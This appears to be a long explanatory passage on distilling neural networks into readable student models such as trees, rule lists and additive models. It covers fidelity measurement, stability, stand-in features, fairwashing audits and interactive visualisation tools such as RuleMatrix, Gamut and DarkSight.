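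Balagopalan and colleagues subtract each group's agreement rate from the overall rate and report the largest shortfall, which can reveal groups that the student matches poorly even when average agreement is high. When the teacher was a neural network, agreement for the worst-served racial group in the law-school data was 11.5 percentage points below the overall rate for a small tree and 13.5 points below for an additive model. On three other datasets, covering income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the largest shortfall for either student was 1.2 points. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. Giving every group equal weight when fitting the tree did not reliably close the gaps, so an auditor who does this still has to measure them.

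An auditor who compares how often the network flags two groups also needs to know the direction of the student's errors. Suppose the network flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B. The student misses a third of the flags in A and flags an additional 10% of B. It agrees with the network on 90% of each group, yet it flags 20% of A and 30% of B, which reverses the disparity. The average signed error shows this shift, at −10 points for A and +10 for B. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two averages equals the student's error in estimating the gap between the groups' flag rates.

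Small groups give uncertain results. If the models agree on 90% of 40 cases, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Even if they agree on all 60 cases in a group, the true rate of disagreement could be about 5%.

Agreement on borderline decisions should be measured separately because people are most likely to contest them. If the student and the network agree on 99% of the 900 applicants far from the bank's cut-off but only 60% of the 100 near it, overall agreement is still 95.1%. Near the cut-off, however, the two models can assign different classes because of a tiny difference in score, such as 0.49 against 0.51. The RMSE for the applicants near the cut-off shows whether the student is slightly off or has missed something important.

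### Fidelity against size

A single fidelity score doesn't show whether a slightly larger student would match the network much better. To find out, one can fit trees with 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 tests and plot their fidelity on the validation set. If agreement goes from 86% to 91%, 94%, 94.5% and 94.7%, the tree with 15 tests is the natural choice. If agreement is still rising steeply at 63 tests, any tree small enough to read leaves out much of what the network does.

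The plot is easier to judge with two horizontal lines, one at the score of the trivial student and one at the score of a large ensemble fitted to the same queries. It should also include a curve for the group with the worst score. In the intensive-care data, trees restricted to fewer features sometimes had larger gaps between groups, so a simplification that lowers the average score only slightly can lower one group's score more.

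*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker) adds a statistical test of whether the teacher's predictions within a leaf vary by more than the randomness of the teacher's training data would explain. The paper's trees for depression screening and reoffending had not captured all the signal after five levels. The test requires an estimate of how much the teacher would change with new training data, which is available for random forests but for few other models.

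### Inputs unlike the training data

A student can match the network on inputs similar to its training data but not on inputs that differ from it. For instance, a decision tree that splits only on income gives everyone above its highest threshold the same score, while the network's output may keep changing as income rises.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a related problem in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention heads determine how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. Researchers often compress these lists to a few dimensions to see what a head responds to.

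The first task was to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings, then compressed the keys and queries in the second layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. With keys and queries of only four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often differed from it, so anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled them.

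Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on one kind of unfamiliar input, new patterns, but not on another, strings nested more deeply than those in training. On the deeper strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

The second task was to predict the next character of code. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on Java functions and compressed one head at a time. They compared the compressed and original networks only on characters that the original predicted correctly. Compressing a head that seemed to help copy names from earlier in the function had the largest effect. The compressed network then matched the original on 75% of the characters in repeated names in Java, and on as few as 61% in languages the network was not trained on. The drop was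 smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. There was no clear drop for more deeply nested Java functions.

These simplified networks kept most of the original's weights and were not trained to match its outputs, so they were not students. But a tree or an additive model shares none of the network's weights or structure, so there is even less reason to expect it to behave like the network on unfamiliar inputs.

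To check for this, the bank can measure fidelity on the most recent applications, on applicants from a region missing from the query set, and on applicants with incomes beyond the query set's range. If fidelity drops, the bank can add such cases to the query set and refit the student, or state the range of inputs the explanation covers.

### Refitting the student

A student can depend on which queries happen to be drawn, as the diabetes trees of Bastani and colleagues did, and a fidelity score doesn't measure this dependence. More queries can make a tree more reproducible even when they barely improve its fidelity. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker found that more queries made trees more reproducible whether the teacher was a small neural network or a forest.

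Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, extend the idea to any type of student. Their method generates many candidate students, picks the one closest to the teacher, and estimates the chance that new queries would favour another. To keep that chance below α for one competitor, the number of queries has to exceed

$$n' = \frac{2 Z_\alpha^2\, \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

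Here d is the difference between the two candidates' average errors, σ² is the variance of that difference from case to case, and Z is 1.645 when α is 5%. Suppose one tree agrees with the network one percentage point more often than another, and exactly one of them agrees with it on 9% of cases. Then σ² is about 0.09, and about 4,900 queries are enough. If the trees differ by only a tenth of a point, the method needs about 490,000. It needs more queries when there are many competitors, because the chances of wrongly choosing each one add up. Larger students have more close competitors, which is another reason to keep students small.

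Each student was refitted 100 times to the same random forest, first with 1,000 queries and then with as many as the method requested, up to 100,000. The table shows how often the most common structure appeared. The formulas are sums and products of features.

| Data | Student | 1,000 queries | Up to 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammograms | Rule list | 21% | 94% |
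| Mammograms | Formula | 66% | 83% |
| Breast-cell samples | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast-cell samples | Rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast-cell samples | Formula | 48% | 95% |

With few queries, even the most common result can be the wrong one to report. The most common rule list for mammograms with 1,000 queries appeared in only 1% of the later runs, where the most common list had the same rules in a different order.

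Zhou, Xu and Hooker counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same places, even if the thresholds differed. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, measure the stability of both features and thresholds. They repeatedly draw new queries for a node and record which feature each draw selects and how much the threshold varies among draws that select the same feature. If 46 of 50 draws select income, the choice of feature is fairly stable. But if the thresholds run from 18,000 to 40,000, a split at 25,000 shouldn't be presented as a meaningful boundary.

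Lu and Lee prove that a split stabilizes as queries increase if there is a single best split, the queries cover the input space evenly, and the algorithm tries every feature and threshold. They also describe how instability spreads down the tree, as a small shift in the first threshold changes which cases reach the next node, and so on. The lowest tests, which matter most for explaining individual cases, are therefore usually the least reliable.

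Different trees can give essentially the same explanation. In the breast-cell data, some trees began with the cells' radius and others with their perimeter, which measure nearly the same thing. A sensible check is to list the claims in the explanation, such as "missed payments matter most for applicants under 30", and count how many of 20 refitted students support each one. For an additive student, one can plot all 20 curves together and disregard any bump that appears in only a few.

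### How high fidelity has to be

How closely the student must match the network depends on how it will be used. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker's depression tree agreed with its forest on 90% of cases and replaced an 88-question survey with at most five questions. If psychiatrists screen patients with the tree, its tests are the reasons for its results, and the 10% of cases where it disagrees with the forest matter only if they make the screening less accurate. If the forest still makes the decisions, the tree gives the wrong explanation of the forest's decision for one patient in ten.

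A developer looking for faults can work with a fairly low score, as long as it clearly beats the trivial baseline, because they can check each suspected fault on the network. The second fraud student, with an F1 of 0.4, could be good enough for this, but not for describing the network in general, since it misses 30 of the 50 flags.

For an audit, the acceptable error depends on the size of the effect the auditor wants to detect. If that effect is a gap of five percentage points between two groups, a student whose signed errors differ by four points between them is useless, however high its average agreement with the network. A difference of half a point would be tolerable, provided the groups are large enough to measure it that precisely.

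The student's average fidelity, however high, cannot replace running the network on an individual's application and on altered copies of it. A fidelity score on a sample also cannot establish that the network never uses a particular feature.

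## How a closely matching student can still mislead

Fidelity compares only outputs, so a student can reproduce nearly all of the teacher's and still give a false idea of which features the teacher uses or why it predicts well. This undermines a common assumption behind mimic learning, described in *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), that people can interpret a student in place of the teacher if the two match closely enough.

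### Students that rely on a stand-in

Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone from certain postcodes and ignores income. If most people in those postcodes earn under 25,000 and most people elsewhere earn more, a student that tests only income can match the network well. If 30 of 1,000 applicants break this pattern, the student's fidelity is 97%, and anyone who reads the student will conclude that the network judges people by income.

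A student that matches its teacher perfectly can still mislead, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove with a simple example in *How do I fool you?* Two features always have the same value. The teacher tests whether one of them is at least zero, and the student tests the other. The two models agree on every case that occurs, but could disagree if someone changed one feature alone. Lakkaraju and Bastani also built three students for a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. All three agreed with the model on more than 97% of cases, but only one used race or gender.

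A student can also make the opposite error and use a feature that the teacher ignores. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history. A linear model cannot capture nonlinear effects of those features, so it may use race to approximate them.

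Students with similar fidelity can also disagree about individuals. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) trained networks to copy other networks' predictions on US census data, then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a few of its units. On an income task, with at most 3% of units switched off, each variant disagreed with the copy it came from on at most about 10% of people. Yet 20% to 74% of people, depending on the setting, got a different prediction from at least one variant, partly because even rare disagreements can affect many people across 5,000 variants. These students were not interpretable models, but a tree's prediction for one person could be just as arbitrary.

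If refitted students swap one feature for another and fidelity barely changes, one feature may be standing in for the other. The bank can test this by fitting one student without postcode and another without income. If both match the network about equally well, the bank should look at the 30 applicants for whom the two features predict different decisions. The student without postcode, which relies on income, is wrong about all 30. If there are too few such applicants, the bank can change only the postcode in real applications and rerun the network. Small changes, such as a move to a neighbouring postcode, are the most informative because they keep the application realistic.

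### Causes in the model and causes in the world

People often mistake a student's rules for facts about what causes the outcome. The diabetes model predicted a lower risk for some patients if they had a fungal nail infection, but the infection does not prevent diabetes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns of this mistake in business research, where readers can mistake explanations of a model for findings about the data. Rudin suggests calling students "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

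Suppose the student's curve shows that applicants with fewer credit cards get lower risk scores. Rerunning the network on an application with one card removed shows whether closing an account would lower that person's score, but not whether it would make the person less likely to default. Finding that out takes an experiment, or a study that accounts for other differences between people with few cards and people with many. Agreement among several accurate models doesn't settle it either, since they can all learn the same misleading correlation.

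Rules that sound like advice need particular care, as do features that result from someone's earlier decision, such as a diagnosis or a closed account. A simple safeguard is to make the network the subject of every rule, as in "the network gives lower scores to people with fewer cards" rather than "having fewer cards reduces the risk of default".

### Missing what makes the teacher better

A student can also match its teacher closely but lack whatever makes the teacher more accurate than a simple model. Eshbaugh studied this with a linearity score, which is the R² between a network's output and the linear model that best fits it. As a basic test, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy data from the function y = x sin(x). The network's R² with the true values was 0.98, while its linearity score was −0.01, which correctly indicated that a straight line could not describe the network.

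On the insurance data, the student scored 0.92 for how closely it matched the network, so it missed 8% of the variation in the network's output. The network's R² with the true costs was only 0.09 higher than the R² of a linear model trained directly on those costs. The student could therefore have missed nearly everything the network had learned beyond a linear trend.

That would make the student about as good as the directly trained model, but not worse. If both minimise squared error on the same cases, they differ by exactly the linear trend in the network's errors. For example, if the network overestimates costs more for older people, the student copies this mistake. But the student's R² was 0.11 lower than the directly trained model's. If such trends explained the whole gap, they would make up most of the network's total error of 0.13, and subtracting them would raise its R² from 0.87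 to about 0.98. Such a simple correction is unlikely to help that much, so part of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or scored the models. Eshbaugh mentions several cases in which students did worse than linear models trained on the data, but gives figures only for this one.

The last test used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on homes from the whole range.

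| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error (RMSE) | Student's error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The student matched the network about equally well for middle and high incomes, but it was much less accurate than the network for middle incomes and more accurate for high ones. Fidelity therefore did not reveal that the network had become unreliable for high incomes.

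To check whether a student has captured the teacher's advantage, one can train the same type of shallow model on the true labels and see how well the student matches the teacher on the cases where that model and the teacher disagree. Suppose the network and a label-trained tree disagree on 60 of 1,000 applicants. A student that matches the network on 935 of the other 940 applicants, but on only 15 of these 60, has a fidelity of 95% yet explains very little of what the network does differently from the label-trained tree.

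### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin sees faults like these as a reason to use a readable model from the start. She argues that explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because a student that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary. Users who cannot tell which explanations are wrong can trust neither the explanations nor the network. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one when something goes wrong.

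Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, the difference in accuracy is often small. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Complexity can also cause mistakes. If each of 130 entries on a form has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the models and correcting the data improved it significantly.

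The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, because some tree ensembles have an exact single-tree equivalent. Such cases still support Rudin's practical advice, since a bank with an exact and readable student should use it and retire the ensemble. Vidal and Ferry mention the compromise of requiring an exact match only in a region of interest. Users can also run both models on each case to find explanations that fail outright, but this doesn't reveal when the student makes the same prediction for different reasons.

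A more serious difficulty is that building a readable model requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses it, as Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues point out in *Fairwashing* (2019). An auditor may not have it. And if the bank replaces its network, the new model cannot explain why the old one refused someone.

The network may also be much more accurate, as it was on handwritten digits. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images but argues that researchers can build some interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy.

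Both sides can accept the test of training a shallow model of the same type as the student on the true labels and comparing its accuracy with the network's, overall and for each group of interest. If the shallow model does as well, there is little reason to keep the network. If it does clearly worse, the difference is the accuracy lost by replacing the network with that type of model. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists or, as a milder rule, requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are. The comparison is fair only if the shallow model is properly tuned, because a careless fit would exaggerate the network's advantage.

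### Distill-and-Compare

The same comparison can also serve as an audit. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed a method for auditors who have a table of past cases with their features, risk scores and true outcomes, but cannot query the model that produced the scores. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the scores rise in line with the actual risk, measured in logits. If they don't, transform them with a rising curve until they do, so that scores and outcomes are on the same scale.
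2. Fit an additive student to the scores.
3. Fit an additive model of the same type to the true outcomes, using the same cases and features.
4. Subtract one model's curves from the other's. Where the student's curve is higher, the scores assign more risk than the outcomes justify.
5. Repeat the fitting on many different splits of the data, and treat a difference as real only if it is large compared with its variation between splits.

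Suppose the student adds 0.9 to the logit for self-employed applicants and the outcome model adds 0.3. The bank's network then overstates their odds of default by a factor of about 1.8 (e^0.6), after accounting for the other features.

Another test checks for missing features. If the scores depend on a useful feature that the auditor doesn't have, both models will tend to make large errors on the same cases, so their errors will be correlated.

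Tan and colleagues first tested the method on risk scores for which they knew which features were used. One score, for weapon possession, was based on New York police stops and added three features with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The student recovered these weights and gave the other features zero weight. For a Chicago police score, the researchers had 16 features, but the police had said the score used only eight. The student's curves were essentially flat for the other eight, which included race and sex.

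For COMPAS, the student and the outcome model agreed on the effect of previous offences. But the COMPAS scores were too low for 18- and 19-year-olds, who had the highest actual risk, and too high for women. They also overstated the risk for Black defendants and understated it for white defendants, relative to the recorded outcomes, which may themselves reflect discrimination.

These findings are uncertain because the student missed the COMPAS scores by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. A linear model and a random forest did no better, and adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The student's errors and the outcome model's errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13, which suggests that important features were missing. If those features are correlated with race, they could explain some of the difference between the race curves.

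Tan and colleagues recommend giving the student features such as race even if the teacher does not use them. If these features are left out, any bias spreads across correlated features such as income and education, where it is harder to see. If the student's curve for race isn't flat, scores differ by race among people who are otherwise similar in the recorded features. This doesn't show that the teacher used race, a conclusion Rudin criticised ProPublica for drawing.

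A bank learns whether applicants default only if it lends to them, so an outcome model trained on lending data may be wrong about the kinds of applicants the bank refuses.

### Explanations chosen to look fair

When many students match a network about equally well, the network's owner can choose the most flattering one. Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" for promoting the false impression that a model is fair. They studied a forest that predicted high income for men more often than for women, by 13 percentage points. They found a rule list that agreed with the forest on 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points.

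In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues extended this to neural networks and other models on four datasets. They found students that were less than half as unfair as their teachers, with fidelity above 81% on reoffending data and at least 90% on the other three datasets. Fidelity was similar on people the students had not been fitted to, and it often stayed high when another model replaced the teacher, as might happen after an update. Looking for a drop in fidelity is therefore not a reliable way to detect fairwashing.

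Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such choices affect trust. They showed 41 law students either the bail model or one of its three student models, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to use it. "Record" in the table means previous jail terms and failures to appear in court, which participants had rated the most relevant features.

| What participants saw | Uses race and gender | Uses record | Agreement with the model | Trusted the model |
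|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Student with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Student with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Student with record only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences are too large for chance alone to explain. Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender were included in the explanations, although the researchers had told everyone that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

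### How an auditor can detect it

The most direct check is to compare the groups using the network's own outputs. If the network approves 60% of men and 47% of women, that gap is the same whichever student is used. The auditor should then compare the student's signed errors for the two groups. For the income forest, these errors must have differed by at least 7.2 points, the difference between the forest's gap and the rule list's. Fairness measures that compare error rates also require the true outcomes.

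The auditor can also fit students independently and find the smallest and largest gaps among those with high fidelity, as Aïvodji and colleagues did in 2021. If the range is wide and the company's student is at its fair end, that student is poor evidence of fairness. Fairwashing was easier with the census data than with the reoffending data because the range was wider.

Asking for a separate explanation for each group also helps. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore how the bail model treated different races and genders, only one trusted it.

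A company explaining a single decision may report only a convenient reason. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group but tells a refused applicant that doubling their income would have got them the loan. An auditor can test for this by rerunning the application with only the group changed, then with changes to features that may stand in for it, such as postcode.

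All these checks fail if the company gives the auditor answers from a different model than the one it uses on the public. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor who relies only on access the company provides cannot detect this, however many queries they send. They propose comparing some of the answers with a source that the company doesn't control. For the bank, that source could be the decision letters that applicants received.

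The two sources rarely match perfectly, even when the company is honest. For example, the auditor might have to guess an applicant's gender from their first name. In a test on census data, such guesses were right 94.2% of the time, so about 7 of 127 comparisons should disagree by chance. If the company had changed 10% of its answers, about 19 should disagree. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to estimate the normal rate of mismatches from independent data, such as a national census, because the company could hide manipulation by overstating that rate.

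## Designing interactive views of the student

The checks described so far require someone who can run the network and calculate fidelity scores. A loan officer reviewing a refusal usually can't do either, so they need a view, which is an interactive display of the student and the results of these checks. The officer has to be able to tell from the view what the student's rules or curves are, where they differ from the network, and whether they hold for the application under review.

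| What the user has to judge | What the view shows | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| What the student's rules or curves are | A tree, a grid of rules or a set of curves | Expand a branch, or filter for rules that use a certain feature |
| Where the student departs from the network | Fidelity beside each rule, branch or curve | Filter for cases where the two models disagree |
| Whether the explanation holds for this case | The case's path or its points on the curves, with both models' outputs | Change an input and rerun both models, or compare the case with a similar one |

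### XFake: several views of one prediction

XFake (Yang, Pentyala and colleagues, 2019), the fake-news detector from the Texas A&M project, estimates the probability that a news item is fake and explains the estimate with several linked displays. The researchers used 5,104 political news items from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, about half of them fake. Each item has up to five attributes: its subject, context, speaker, target and the statement itself. The researchers reduced PolitiFact's ratings to "true" and "fake", counting "half true" statements as true.

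Three analysers score each item:

- MIMIC looks at the attributes. Its teacher is a deep network, and its student is a set of 80 decision trees trained on the network's soft labels.
- ATTN looks at the meaning of the statement. It is a neural network that gives each word or phrase a weight, and XFake displays these weights as importance scores.
- PERT looks at writing style, using eight features such as the share of nouns and whether the statement contains a question mark. It is a boosted tree ensemble. To measure a feature's importance, XFake replaces its value with random noise and records how much the prediction changes.

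On the 510 validation items, their accuracies were 67.1%, 67.3% and 53.2%. XFake weights the analysers in proportion to these figures:

fake score = 0.36 × MIMIC + 0.36 × ATTN + 0.28 × PERT

If the analysers give an item 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its score is 0.75. PERT gets more than a quarter of the weight, even though guessing would be right about half the time and a three-point lead on 510 items could easily be luck.

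For one item with a score of 0.76, a bar chart showed that the statement mattered more than the other attributes. A heat map over the text shaded more important words, such as "invited" and "Russia", darker. Another bar chart showed that the shares of proper nouns, adjectives and nouns had raised the score. XFake also retrieved similar items from its training data, one with a matching context and statement and another that shared the word "Obama".

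These displays all give instance-level explanations. The 80 trees do too, but users can also expand their branches to explore the student as a whole. Each tree highlights the path that the current item follows, which ends with that tree's contribution to the score.

Still, 80 highlighted paths are too many to follow for one news item. The tests along those paths may also be unreadable if they use single numbers from MIMIC's word embeddings.

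Only the MIMIC part of XFake contains a student, so the trees cover 36% of the weight in the final score. XFake also doesn't show how often the trees agree with the deep network. Yang and colleagues leave unclear whether MIMIC's part of the score comes from the trees or the network. If it comes from the network, users need to know when the trees disagree with it.

The team tested XFake with 147 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants judged whether news items were true and guessed what XFake would predict. The explanations helped them understand and predict the system's behaviour, but took extra time to read. The paper gives no figures for either effect and doesn't show how much each display contributed.

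### Rules in a grid

RuleMatrix (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) displays a distilled rule list as a grid. It is designed for people such as doctors and financial analysts who work with a model but know little about machine learning. The software estimates how the training data are distributed, draws new cases from that distribution, labels them with the teacher and fits a rule list to the labeled cases. For neural networks with one to four hidden layers, the lists agreed with the teacher on 87% to 98% of test cases across seven datasets.

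Each row of the grid is a rule and each column is a feature. Since the columns stay in the same order, a user can look down the "age" column to compare every condition on age. Each condition appears as a shaded range over a small chart of the data, and the row ends with the predicted class and its probability.

To the left of the grid, a stream representing all the cases runs down the list. At each rule, the cases it covers branch off and the stream narrows. This shows the order of the rules, which many students in the Bastani study overlooked.

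To the right, each rule has a fidelity score from 0 to 100, which is green above 80, yellow from 50 to 80 and red below 50. A separate bar shows the network's predictions for the rule's cases, with stripes marking the wrong ones. Users can therefore tell a rule that misrepresents the network from one that correctly describes one of the network's mistakes. The threshold for green is generous, though, because a rule with a score of 81 disagrees with the network on almost one in five of its cases.

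Users can collapse rules that cover few cases or filter the data to a group of interest. They can also enter their own case to see the network's prediction, the rule that applies, and whether the two agree.

Ming and colleagues used these filters to look for errors in a diabetes network that was 79% accurate on its training data. They inferred from the rules that the network could easily classify younger patients and those with very high or low blood sugar. They filtered these patients out, along with others who showed clear signs of having or not having diabetes. The network was only 56% accurate on the 62 who remained. Adding 31 training cases resampled from this group raised the average test accuracy of retrained networks from 72.4% to 75.5%.

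In the user test, nine people, most of them graduate students in computer science, took a short tutorial and then used the grid to answer questions about a list of 20 rules distilled from a diabetes network. Of their 126 answers, 120 were correct. They identified the rule that best represented the network in 17 of 18 attempts, and correctly predicted the network's output for a given patient every time. People with this background can therefore read the grid after a short tutorial, but the test didn't compare it with a plain list, so it isn't evidence that the grid works better.

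### A student tree that users can prune

Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, adapted the idea to a tree. Each node is a pie chart of the classes among its cases, and thicker branches carry more cases. Pointing at a node shows its fidelity, and clicking it collapses its subtree into a leaf. A bar at the top of the screen shows how this changes the whole tree's fidelity. Users can set the fidelity they want with a slider, and the program prunes the tree to match. A table next to the tree lists each leaf as a rule, with its own fidelity.

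The trade-off between size and fidelity can be steep. For a neural network trained on FICO credit data, the figures were:

| Maximum depth | Nodes in the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 101 | 94.2% |
| 8 | 203 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 291 | 99.3% |
| 14 | 325 | 100% |

Even the smallest of these trees has 50 tests, so users need to collapse branches to get an overview. The fidelity scores may also be too high. Di Castro and Bertini mention no separate test set, and a deep enough tree can reproduce nearly any set of labels on the cases it was fitted to. A slider based on inflated scores would lead users to keep branches that only fit noise.

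Five people with extensive machine-learning experience tried the view. They all read the rules correctly in a training exercise on a small flower dataset, then explored the credit data. Two spent almost an hour on it and drew conclusions about how several features affected the predictions, and one found unusual cases using the pie charts. The researchers did not check these conclusions against the network or measure their accuracy.

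### Curves linked to single cases

Gamut is a view of an additive model. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) trained the model directly on true outcomes, so it has no teacher, but they suggest that an additive model could also explain a more complex one.

One panel shows the curve for each feature, with a histogram underneath to show where data are scarce. A second panel explains single predictions with a waterfall chart, which starts at the average prediction and adds a bar for each feature's contribution. The third is a table of all the cases, and selecting one puts a dot on every curve at that case's value. Moving the cursor along a curve shows how the prediction would change if that feature had a different value.

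Comparing two waterfall charts can show that similar predictions have different reasons. A model of house prices predicted $190,606 for one house and $188,620 for another. The first house's quality rating of 8 added $22,295, while the second's rating of 6 subtracted $14,340, and other features offset most of this difference.

Gamut would need two changes to display a student. Its waterfall chart would end at the student's output, so it would need another bar for the gap between that output and the network's. Moving the cursor along a curve would also have to rerun the network, because the curve shows only how changing the input would affect the student's output.

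Twelve data scientists at a large technology company each spent an hour and a half with Gamut, and all could answer the questions they were given about the models. One saw in a waterfall chart that many small contributions added up to a sizeable part of a prediction, so looking at only the top few features would have been misleading. But participants were quick to rationalize explanations without first asking whether they were correct. This habit is riskier with a student than with Gamut's own model, whose curves exactly determine its predictions.

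### A map of the network's outputs

DarkSight turns a classifier's outputs into a two-dimensional map. Xu, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, give each image a position on the map, and a student has to reproduce the network's soft label from the position alone. The student represents each class as a cloud of points around a centre:

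$$P(\text{class } k \mid y) = \frac{\pi_k\, t_k(y)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, t_j(y)}$$

Here y is the image's position, π_k is the overall share of class k, and t_k(y) is the density of that class's cloud at y. Training simultaneously moves the points and reshapes the clouds until the student's probabilities match the network's. An image to which the network assigns equal probability of being a 4 or a 9 ends up between those two clouds.

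The student and the network chose the same class for at least 99.7% of images in each of three tests with 10,000 images. Such high agreement is easier to reach because training fits each image's position to the network's output for that same image. Placing a new image on the map therefore requires running the network first. The best position also depends only on the soft label, so the map doesn't show which parts of an image the network responded to.

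The map helps find doubtful cases. On the map for a network trained on small photographs, 38 images lay along a curve between the planes and the birds, and the network's probabilities shifted gradually from one class to the other along the curve. On maps made with t-SNE, a popular method for plotting complex data, the same images were crowded into a small area and the transition was hard to see. On a map of handwritten digits, neighbouring 2s that the network had mistaken for 7s had long top strokes and no curl at the bottom. A developer could then examine one of these with a local method such as DeepVID.

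Xu and colleagues evaluated DarkSight through their own case studies and numerical comparisons with t-SNE, so there is no evidence on how well other people can interpret the maps. Such gaps are common. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) reports that 196 of 542 papers on visualisations meant to increase trust in AI included no evaluation.

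### Showing disagreement beside every explanation

A view should show how well each rule, branch or curve matches the network, because a single overall fidelity score is not enough. It should also show both models' outputs for the current case and, if they disagree, withhold the student's explanation, as REASONX does by default.

In simulations, *SAILS* (2026) found that plots drawn from additive student models contained artefacts when the true function had interactions that the students could not represent. Users cannot identify these artefacts from the shape of the curve alone.

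The RuleMatrix test shows that people can read fidelity marks, and the Gamut study suggests that they may not question an explanation unless prompted. Neither study compared people's decisions with and without the marks, so there is only indirect evidence that showing disagreement makes people more careful.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) instead displays disagreement between explanation methods. It explains a random forest with three heat maps, one from LIME and two from methods based on Shapley values. Squares on the heat maps show how many of the forest's rules use each range of a feature. On German credit data, the three methods agreed about the effect of having other instalment plans, but the rule counts suggested the opposite effect.

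Such a conflict is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. A rule that affects only a few cases adds as much to the count as one that affects many, so a range can have a large square yet hardly influence the predictions. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right either, since several methods can share a fault. Comparing the student with the network is a more direct check.

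Three experts tried XALIGN on weather data. All three thought it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction. The meteorologist, who knew less about explanation methods than the other two, found it harder to relate the rules to the heat maps. Bank staff might have the same difficulty, so a loan officer's screen could show only that the student and the network disagree, and specialists could compare the methods.

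### Linking the two levels

Selecting a case should highlight its path in the tree or its points on the curves, and selecting a rule should show the cases it covers. The loan officer can then see whether an applicant is typical of the rule or close to one of its limits.

The best evidence for showing both explanations of single cases and curves for the whole model comes from the Gamut study, where all 12 participants used both and often moved between them. Those new to machine learning preferred explanations of single cases, more experienced participants used the curves more, and the most experienced combined the two easily. But everyone had both, so the study doesn't show that people would have done worse with only one.

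Linked views can also confuse users. Some participants at first thought a waterfall chart described the whole model. Hohman and colleagues found that everyone understood the connections by the end of the 90-minute session, but a loan officer may not get that much practice. Plain labels such as "this applicant" and "all applicants" are a simple precaution, although nobody in these studies tested them.

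### Limiting what is on screen

Ming and colleagues consider RuleMatrix's readability validated only for lists with fewer than 60 rules and 20 features. RuleExplorer, a later system for tree ensembles, shows 80 rules at a time, a number Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) chose because of screen space and advice from experts at banks and trading companies. Neither limit comes from an experiment that varied the number of rules and measured how well people understood them. Factors other than the number of parts also matter, since participants in the Bastani study did better with a 31-node tree than with a much shorter rule list.

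Views that hide some rules usually drop the ones that cover few cases first, but these can reveal a fault in the model. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that approves a credit card because the applicant has a driving licence. RuleExplorer therefore searches for 80 rules that together match the ensemble closely but include some unusual ones. Users can select a rule to bring up similar hidden rules, so they can explore an ensemble with more than 50,000 rules one screen at a time.

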